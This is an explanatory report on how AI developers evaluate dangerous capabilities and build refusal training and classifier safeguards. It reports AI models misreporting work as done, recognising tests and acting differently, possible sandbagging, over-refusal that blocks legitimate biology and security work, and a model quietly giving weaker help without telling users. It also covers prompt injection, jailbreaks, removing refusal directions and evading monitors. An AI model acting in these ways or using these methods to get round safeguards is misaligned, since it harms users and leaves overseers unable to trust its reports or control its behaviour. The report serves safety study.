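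OpenAI began taking precautions before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it was introducing stronger protection for the model's weights, isolated test environments and monitoring of all work in which Astra acted as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Many of the precautions were already in place when OpenAI formally designated the model Critical.

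More testing could resolve OpenAI's doubts because its experts could safely attack copies of real software. Anthropic cannot ask a team to build a novel weapon and see whether it works, so further tests of a model near CB-2 may leave the company as uncertain as before.

### Mythos 5 and automated AI research

Anthropic also had to decide whether Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were easier to judge because they were less capable than Mythos Preview, which the company had already placed below the threshold. Mythos 5 was more capable than all three, so Anthropic had to assess it directly.

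Automated tests did little to settle whether Mythos 5 could automate research. Anthropic had designed a set of research tasks to rule this capability out, reasoning that a model that failed them probably lacked skills needed to accelerate research. Mythos 5 exceeded the top human standard on all but one, a compiler-writing task on which it scored 85.3% against a standard of 90%. The results could therefore no longer rule the capability out, but they did not establish it either, because passing such tasks does not show that a model can automate research.

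Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model. It reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version and found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it wrongly reported work as done or checked. In one case, the model reported that a software release was healthy after checking for only one kind of error. When it later investigated the resulting incident, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

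These mistakes are good evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace Anthropic's whole research staff, which is one way to cross the threshold. They would be more informative alongside a count of similar mistakes by human engineers. They do little to rule out the other way to cross it, a doubling in the speed of AI progress, because an assistant that needs supervision can still make its users much faster.

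To assess the speed of AI progress, Anthropic used an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 and Mythos Preview 158.91, and both were about equally far above the earlier trend. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had begun to accelerate its own development, the newer model should have been further above it. But the 95% interval for Mythos 5 ran from 157.32 to 165.39, so the index could easily miss a modest acceleration. Anthropic's internal measures also showed that progress was well short of double its earlier speed, but the company withholds some of these measures for competitive reasons.

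METR ran its own assessment, and Anthropic published an excerpt. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR tested had solved. But it misread some detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR could not establish an upper limit, and said it would need more difficult tasks to do so by testing alone.

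METR therefore relied partly on trends. Its results were consistent with a model improving at roughly the expected rate, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported this view. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information. Anthropic cites METR's conclusion as consistent with its own, but METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, so the two conclusions are not fully independent.

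### Why a low score may be wrong

Developers who argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it failed a test are assuming that the model performed as well as it could, as *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out. Often it did not, because the testers' methods for drawing out its abilities were weak. On one test of avoiding detection by a monitor, Mythos 5 succeeded close to 0% of the time with the standard prompt and 9.2% of the time with a prompt that Anthropic had optimised automatically. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that developers reconsider their confidence in a test when similar methods have missed an ability elsewhere.

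A model can also stop too soon. In one of Anthropic's research tests, the model has to make a small language model train as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 averaged a 32.64-times speed-up, compared with 50.67 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In the transcripts, Opus 4.8 usually made a single round of further improvements and then decided the result was good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, which suggests that it had the ability but used it less consistently.

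A software fault made scores on the same test vary with the hardware. Training time depended on the processor, and Anthropic had not fixed which processor each run would use. In June 2026, the company corrected the fault and retested its recent models.

| Model | Increase after the correction | Published speed-up | Corrected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2% | 30.09 times | 30.75 times |
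| Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 22.33 times | 35.52 times |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% | 34.77 times | 50.67 times |
| Mythos Preview | 43% | 42.42 times | 60.81 times |
| Mythos 5 | Not applicable | None | 69.61 times |

The fault had distorted comparisons between models. Opus 4.7 was about 16% better than Opus 4.6 in the published figures, but 65% better in the corrected ones. If Anthropic had compared Mythos 5's score with the published one for Mythos Preview, it would have seen a jump of 64% instead of 14%. The company also found that it had printed the wrong score in Sonnet 4.6's system card, 16.53 instead of 22.33. These errors did not change any decision about a threshold, because recent models had long since passed the level that this test could rule out. But errors of this size matter more when developers rely on trends, because a faulty test can hide an acceleration or create a false one.

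Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In one safety test, Mythos 5 found a prescription, due to be dispensed automatically, for ten times the normal dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered which behaviour would be correct for the evaluation.

Anthropic used two methods to look for evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity, and also asked the model afterwards how likely it was that it had been tested. All three methods showed high rates of awareness, but their results agreed only weakly. The model was least suspicious of scenarios based on real coding sessions. When researchers suppressed an internal pattern associated with acting differently under observation, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more. This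 is only tentative evidence that awareness had been improving the model's behaviour, because suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes changed the rate of misbehaviour by a similar amount.

A model's awareness that it is being evaluated could raise or lower its score on a capability test. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5 justified helping with one dangerous biology task partly by saying the task seemed to be an evaluation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

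A model could also deliberately underperform ("sandbag"), for instance to avoid the restrictions that would follow a high score. Anthropic saw no concerning cases in the final Mythos 5, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect an attempt by Astra to sandbag covertly.

This weakens OpenAI's evidence for ruling out Critical ability in biology and High ability in AI research, but not the finding that Astra has Critical cyber ability, because a model cannot produce a working exploit by holding back. Shah and colleagues recommend watching how scores change as models grow, since an unexpected result might indicate sandbagging. But a drop can have a more ordinary cause, as Opus 4.8's low score on the training test shows.

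### Acting on doubt

If the evidence does not settle the question, a developer can treat the model as over the threshold. The argument for doing so is that wrongly leaving out safeguards could do far more harm than wrongly adding them. Let *p* be the chance that the model is over the threshold, *H* the expected harm if it is and has no extra safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If *H* is 100 times *C*, any chance above 1% is enough. Developers cannot measure these quantities well, but waiting for near-certainty would make sense only if they thought *C* was nearly as large as *H*.

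For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in effect reversed the burden of proof. It would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, because of the model's strong results and how Anthropic had treated earlier models. OpenAI likewise treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on people doing legitimate work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the model's safeguards could interrupt defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Blocking defensive work can increase risk if security flaws go unfixed for longer.

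Once a developer has applied strong safeguards, the remaining risk depends mainly on how well those safeguards work, so it matters less whether the model is just above or just below a threshold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* draws a related distinction, treating a model's ability to recognise tests as a serious objection to arguments that the model lacks a capability, but not to arguments based on controlling the model.

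Anthropic followed this reasoning when it had doubts about whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold. It judged that the model had not, but still gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology and planned to reserve the full biological abilities for vetted users. These measures should limit the damage if the judgement was wrong.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold still matters where the safeguards do not apply. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable, determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such states currently prioritize this. But if one succeeded, the classifiers would be irrelevant and the danger would depend on what the model can do. Safeguards for customers also do not slow AI research inside Anthropic, where staff use the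 model to help build its successors.

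## Training a model to refuse

A developer that decides a model needs safeguards usually begins by training it to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so the model keeps the new behaviour whether it is used in an app, through an API or inside another company's product, as long as nobody changes the weights again.

### From a written policy to a changed model

Training starts with a written policy that defines acceptable answers for each kind of risk, such as weapons or cyberattacks. The developer gathers example requests, including harmful ones, harmless ones and many that are hard to classify. The model answers them, and a grader scores each answer against the policy. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, suppose a model gives four responses to a dangerous request, and one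 is a refusal. If the grader gives the refusal 1 point and the others 0, the update makes a refusal slightly more likely next time.

Developers usually train the model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. The main methods differ in where the scores come from and how much of the policy developers show the model.

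In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The reward model can score far more answers than people could. But it combines many preferences into one number, so the score may not show which rule an answer broke. OpenAI has also used rule-based rewards, which divide the policy into clauses and give feedback on each. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, replaces much of the human labelling with an AI model that critiques and compares answers according to written principles.

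OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that human feedback and Constitutional AI use the policy only to label answers. The model is never given the policy, so it has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI instead teaches the policy's text to a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant part of the policy before each example request, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. Another model, which can also read the policy, filters out bad answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy text and fine-tunes the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns what the policy says and can apply it without the text. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, again with a grader that can read the policy. Nobody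 has to write example answers by hand, and the model can spend time reasoning about a borderline request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguised a request for help hiding payments from the police. The o1 model worked out the real request in its reasoning, found the rule that applied and refused.

### Limiting the answer

A policy that divides requests into allowed and forbidden works badly for dual-use subjects, in which the same information can serve research or an attack. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered one with detailed figures and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious but asked for the same information, so a user could get around the refusal by rewording the question.

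OpenAI's solution, first used in GPT-5, is to judge the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The model learns to answer harmless questions fully, to give only general information when the details would be dangerous, and to refuse, explain why and offer alternatives when even general information would be unsafe. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores an answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* × *s*. The invented scores below show how this works for a dual-use question.

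| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete working instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Overview with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Safe overview with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model scores highest when it helps as much as it safely can. If OpenAI added the scores instead of multiplying them, giving dangerous instructions would earn 1.0, almost as much as the 1.1 for a bare refusal.

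OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity so that the model considers whether an answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, it should withhold even information it would otherwise give.

To test safe completion, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with this method and one to refuse, and kept everything else the same. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and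 the other version's 30% of the time.

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. Of its unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so safe completions may explain only part of this gap.

Other researchers have also moved beyond bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and safer alternatives to refusals without changing which requests count as acceptable. The graders behind OpenAI's reward are given only a request and its final answer, so they can miss harm that a user causes by combining acceptable answers from separate conversations.

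### Training against an automated attacker

Training on ordinary examples doesn't prepare a model for people who try to trick it. In adversarial training, an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model to respond correctly to them. The attacker then has to find different inputs that make it fail.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red and several defending models learned at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have scored well by refusing to do anything.

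This work mainly concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the ones a model should follow, often by hiding them in a webpage or email that an AI agent reads. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. It also took control of an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and used it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

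OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals. But Sol remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. OpenAI later tested Sol and Astra, without classifiers, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by GPT-Red and other attacking models.

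| Harmful subject | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The table exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly accounts for Sol's scores. Astra's high scores could also be misleading if the model had only learned to recognise the style of the attackers used in training. To check this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

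OpenAI published only the combined scores, but these are enough to calculate Astra's minimum refusal rate against the unfamiliar attacker. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cyber prompts. Even if all of those failures were in the unfamiliar half, it refused 83% of that half (100 − 2 × 8.5). The same calculation gives almost 95% for high-risk biology. Astra had therefore learned something more general than how to recognize a familiar attacker.

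A fixed set of prompts is an easier test than an attacker who keeps trying. If Astra had a 91.5% chance of refusing each of ten independent attempts, it would refuse all ten only about 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also uses attackers that adapt during a conversation, and counts the defence as successful only if every attempt fails. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

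### Two ways to be wrong

A model can err by helping with a request it should refuse (unsafe compliance) or by refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). A high refusal rate on jailbreaks doesn't by itself show that a model can distinguish the two kinds of request, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI warns that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

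In OpenAI's biology tests, Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most dangerous requests and Astra to 0.2%, but Astra refused 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol. Suppose that 100,000 people each send a biology request, and that 100 of the requests are severely dangerous and the rest are harmless. At the tested rates, Sol would give unsafe answers to about 6 of the dangerous requests and refuse about 1,100 of the harmless ones. Astra would give an average of 0.2 unsafe answers to the dangerous requests and refuse about 2,200 of the harmless ones.

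| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 100 dangerous requests | About 6 | Fewer than 1 |
| Refusals of 99,900 harmless requests | About 1,100 | About 2,200 |

Astra would prevent between five and six unsafe answers but refuse about 1,100 more harmless requests, or about 200 for each unsafe answer prevented. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the unsafe answers could help someone make a weapon, but not if they are only mildly risky. The real numbers would differ, because test prompts are usually harder than ordinary ones and nobody knows the true share of dangerous requests. But when harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones, even a tiny rise in over-refusal affects many people.

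In refusal training, a Pareto improvement means that a model answers fewer harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, or the reverse. OpenAI reported such an improvement for o1 in 2024, and again for Astra on a broad set of difficult requests. The biology results show that an overall improvement can hide a trade-off in one subject. SecureBio found a similar trade-off when it tested Astra with its safeguards on. Compared with Sol, the system refused more of the requests it should refuse (82.9% against 66.2%) but allowed fewer harmless ones (95.3% against 99%).

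Resistance to jailbreaks can also improve while ordinary behaviour gets slightly worse. Astra resisted cyber jailbreaks far better than Sol, but its average safety score on cyber conversations from real use was lower, at 0.970 compared with 0.983.

A developer can train a model to refuse more for some users than for others. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter setting that the company can turn on for accounts it considers higher risk. With this setting on, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally answer.

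### Why refusal can be brittle

Researchers have looked inside models to find out why a small change to a request can defeat a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model writes each token based on the tokens before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. If the answer begins differently, the training has much less influence on what follows. The paper's evidence came from the open-weight model families Gemma and Llama 2.

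*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a similar concentration in chat models' internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average activity for harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, as the difference between two points on a map does. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed this direction from their activity. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

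Later work has shown that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this internal representation of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. It is easiest to detect at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a defence could use it to stop the answer partway.

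*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, with additional features that affect how the model phrases each kind.

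The extra directions do not necessarily make refusal more robust. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed one direction from each of four models, and each gave far more harmful answers. Six kinds of jailbreak also weakened this direction, by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong call such refusal "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. The 2024 result therefore still holds in practice, although its account of the mechanism was incomplete.

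Refusal may depend on only a few directions in a model's internal activity because the training examples are repetitive. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a model with about a billion weights and found that refusals in training data often begin with the same words. This pushes the model's internal activity in much the same direction for every harmful request. Labunets measures the variety of the openings by their stable rank, which is 1 divided by the share of examples that begin with the most common token. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. More varied openings were associated with refusals that were harder to remove, but this evidence comes from a single small model.

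#### Repairs

Coalson and Hong tried to give models several independent ways to refuse. They found a direction on which a model's refusals depended, blocked it and trained the model to refuse without it. They then repeated the process, blocking every direction they had found so far. Across six kinds of jailbreak, attacks on models trained this way succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests. Some other defences made models refuse many more harmless requests. One cut the average success rate of attacks on a Llama 2 model from 14.2% to 2.2%, but the model then answered only 30% of harmless questions that sound alarming, down from 72%.

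*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses the weakness after the first few words of an answer. The researchers trained three models in stages and measured how strongly each one avoided unsafe text at every point in an answer. The total effect was about three times as large as with standard training, and still 2.7 times as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. As a result, attacks that got past the opening of an answer succeeded less often.

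Developers cannot confirm that a repair worked just by counting refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four open models. All four refused every request when set to choose the most likely next token each time. The researchers then followed other likely continuations and added up the probabilities of those that became harmful. The total was 0.4% for a Qwen model and 21.1% for a Mistral model.

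Kapoor and colleagues also rewrote the requests using 18 known jailbreaks and took the worst result for each request. The probability of a harmful response rose to 90.7% for the Qwen model and 78.2% for the Mistral model, reversing their order. A model that seems very safe under direct requests can thus be more vulnerable to jailbreaks than one that seems less safe.

Most of these studies used small open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal activity. Outsiders cannot check whether refusal in Astra or Mythos 5 has the same structure. Astra's results suggest that adversarial training can make refusals much harder to defeat, but they do not show whether those refusals still depend on a few internal features.

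### The ability remains

Refusal training makes a model less likely to use an ability for a harmful request, without removing the ability. The experiments on internal directions show this, since a model that stops refusing gives harmful help without learning anything new.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found signs of the same thing in small models that had learned to reason about safety from larger ones. When these models gave an unsafe answer, their internal activity stayed closer to that of the original model than when they answered safely. In many of these cases, more than half of eight new answers to the same request were safe. The new behaviour had made the old one less common without replacing it. Pathmanathan and Huang used the difference in internal activity to select a safer answer from the eight, which reduced the success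 of attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests.

A model trained to refuse a task can still have much of the ability to do it. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required it to write an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access in which OpenAI relaxes the restrictions for vetted defenders. A jailbreak may not recover all of that ability, and OpenAI's testers measure how much a model loses when a jailbreak succeeds, but refusal training doesn't ensure that the loss will be large. A developer that relied on refusals alone would need them to work in every conversation, even with the most persistent attackers.

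## Classifiers and fallback models around the model

A model's refusals depend on the same weights that contain the dangerous ability. Classifiers provide a separate check on each conversation, and the developer can retrain them without changing the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with new classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). It also kept an older, narrower set that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons.

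### One request through Fable 5

Suppose a user running Fable 5 as a coding agent asks it to turn a browser crash into a working exploit. As Fable 5 processes the request, a very small classifier called a probe uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to score how likely the conversation is to involve harmful cyber activity. Anthropic runs the probe on all traffic. Most conversations score low and continue normally.

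If the score is high, the system sends the conversation to a separate language model trained as a classifier. This second check takes far more computation per conversation, but few conversations need it. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into those to allow, those to monitor and those to block. The blocked requests include writing an exploit.

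In Anthropic's apps, the request then goes automatically to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API normally gets a refusal with a reason and a category, but its developer can choose automatic fallback instead.

Fallback gives an honest user a useful answer and limits a dishonest one to a weaker model. On the Firefox test, for example, Opus 4.8 rarely completed an exploit, while Mythos 5 usually did. The classifiers triggered consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5 offers no more uplift on cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. That conclusion assumes the user isn't trying to evade the classifiers. The fallback model must also be safe enough in the subject concerned, and the right choice can differ between subjects. Anthropic's *Made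 with Fable 5.1*, the September launch announcement for the next version, reports tests in which blocked cyber tasks went to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology tasks went to the newer Opus 5.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company produces training data for these detectors. Staff write a constitution, a list of rules about which content is acceptable. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. With Claude's help, staff use the rules to generate many acceptable and unacceptable requests and answers. They translate these into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the subject in unfamiliar forms. They also add harmless requests written by a contractor to reduce false alarms. If a new kind of attack appears, staff can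 change the rules and generate new examples.

The first system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The answer classifier worked while the model was still writing, so it could stop an answer partway. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the request classifier can block attempts to get around the answer classifier.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but if real, it would mean 380 extra refusals per 100,000 conversations.

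To train Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected conversations that broke its rules and varied them to imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It gave long agentic tasks extra weight in the training data because they make widespread abuse possible.

### Checking everything cheaply

The two original classifiers checked the request and the answer separately, so attackers learned to make each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore tested an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more to run.

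To reduce compute, a smaller classifier screened conversations before a larger one. The small classifier only decided which conversations the larger one should examine, so it could raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. It sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. In the final design, a probe replaced the small classifier.

Probes need little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score *z*. The formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns the score into a probability of harm. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

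The probe has to judge an answer before the model has finished writing it, and a single odd token can produce a high score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training. In an invented example, one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. That token alone would imply a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of about −1.4 implies only 20%.

Another difficulty is that each training label describes a whole exchange, although a harmful answer may begin with a harmless introduction. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score such introductions as harmful. The researchers instead give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the introduction as harmless without being penalised.

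Probes and separate classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, so combining the two stopped more attacks than using either alone. In the system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final score for an escalated conversation is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. This fits the finding that a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

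The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Serious weaknesses found per million red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
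| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test that ran the final design in the background on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the full system would have refused 50. The paper estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Opus 4, a larger model.

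The clearest improvement is that the newer system uses less computation. Anthropic also says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025 to 0.05%. But in the newer comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the reduction about a third. Developers can also lower the refusal rate by raising the score at which they block, so the figure means little without the detection rate at the same setting.

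The evidence that the final design resists attacks better than the earlier two-classifier cascade is weaker. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. If the final design were no better than the cascade, they would still have found at most one nearly half the time.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When harmful conversations are very rare, even an accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second classifier then checks the flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the correct flags but only 2% of the false ones. The table shows the result for 10 million conversations, using these invented figures.

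| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | Not applicable |
| Flagged at the first stage | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | About 90 | About 200 | 31% |

If *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because *p* is so small, reducing false alarms raises this share far more than improving detection does. A first stage that detected every harmful conversation would raise it only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 1.9%.

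The second stage removes 98% of the false alarms but also lets through about five more attacks. It works this well only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, as a probe and a separate classifier do. If both wrongly flagged the same harmless phrases, the second would keep many more than 2% of the false alarms.

A 31% chance of being right may justify sending a request to a weaker model. It is a poor basis for banning someone's account.

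### What broad classifiers cost users

Anthropic accepted many false alarms to release Fable 5 sooner. Besides requests it considers dangerous, Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, it reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, so up to about 5% had at least one. If 5% of sessions had a fallback and one session in 100,000 was harmful, as in the invented example, at most one in 5,000 of the sessions with a fallback would have been harmful.

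Security researchers soon complained about the safeguards. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said Fable 5 rejected any request even loosely related to cybersecurity, including one to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another specialist, said that asking the model to write secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.

Biologists faced the broadest restrictions because the classifiers initially blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic wrote that it had known this would frustrate them, but that narrowing the classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. To show why biology is difficult for classifiers, it cited captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. That work could look dangerous out of context.

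On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a revised classifier that had reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85% in testing. Staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Users could get more help from Fable 5 with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors and nurses could use it for more clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, the work that the original restrictions had affected most.

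In September, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in false alarms on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, which is a narrower claim than a reduction in all biology fallbacks. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but neither announcement gives the share of dangerous requests it catches.

Better training can teach a classifier to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about a weapon. But an honest virologist and a dishonest one may make the same request, and no classifier can tell them apart from the request alone. The developer needs to know who is asking in these cases, so Anthropic and OpenAI offer exemptions to vetted users.

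### The hidden limits on AI development

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also restricted the model's help with building frontier AI, including work on large-scale training systems and AI chip design. The company was worried about accelerating other developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. It did not plan to tell users when the restrictions applied.

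The system card disclosed the policy, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage. Fable 5 would give less effective help instead of falling back to another model. Anthropic planned to do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. It expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

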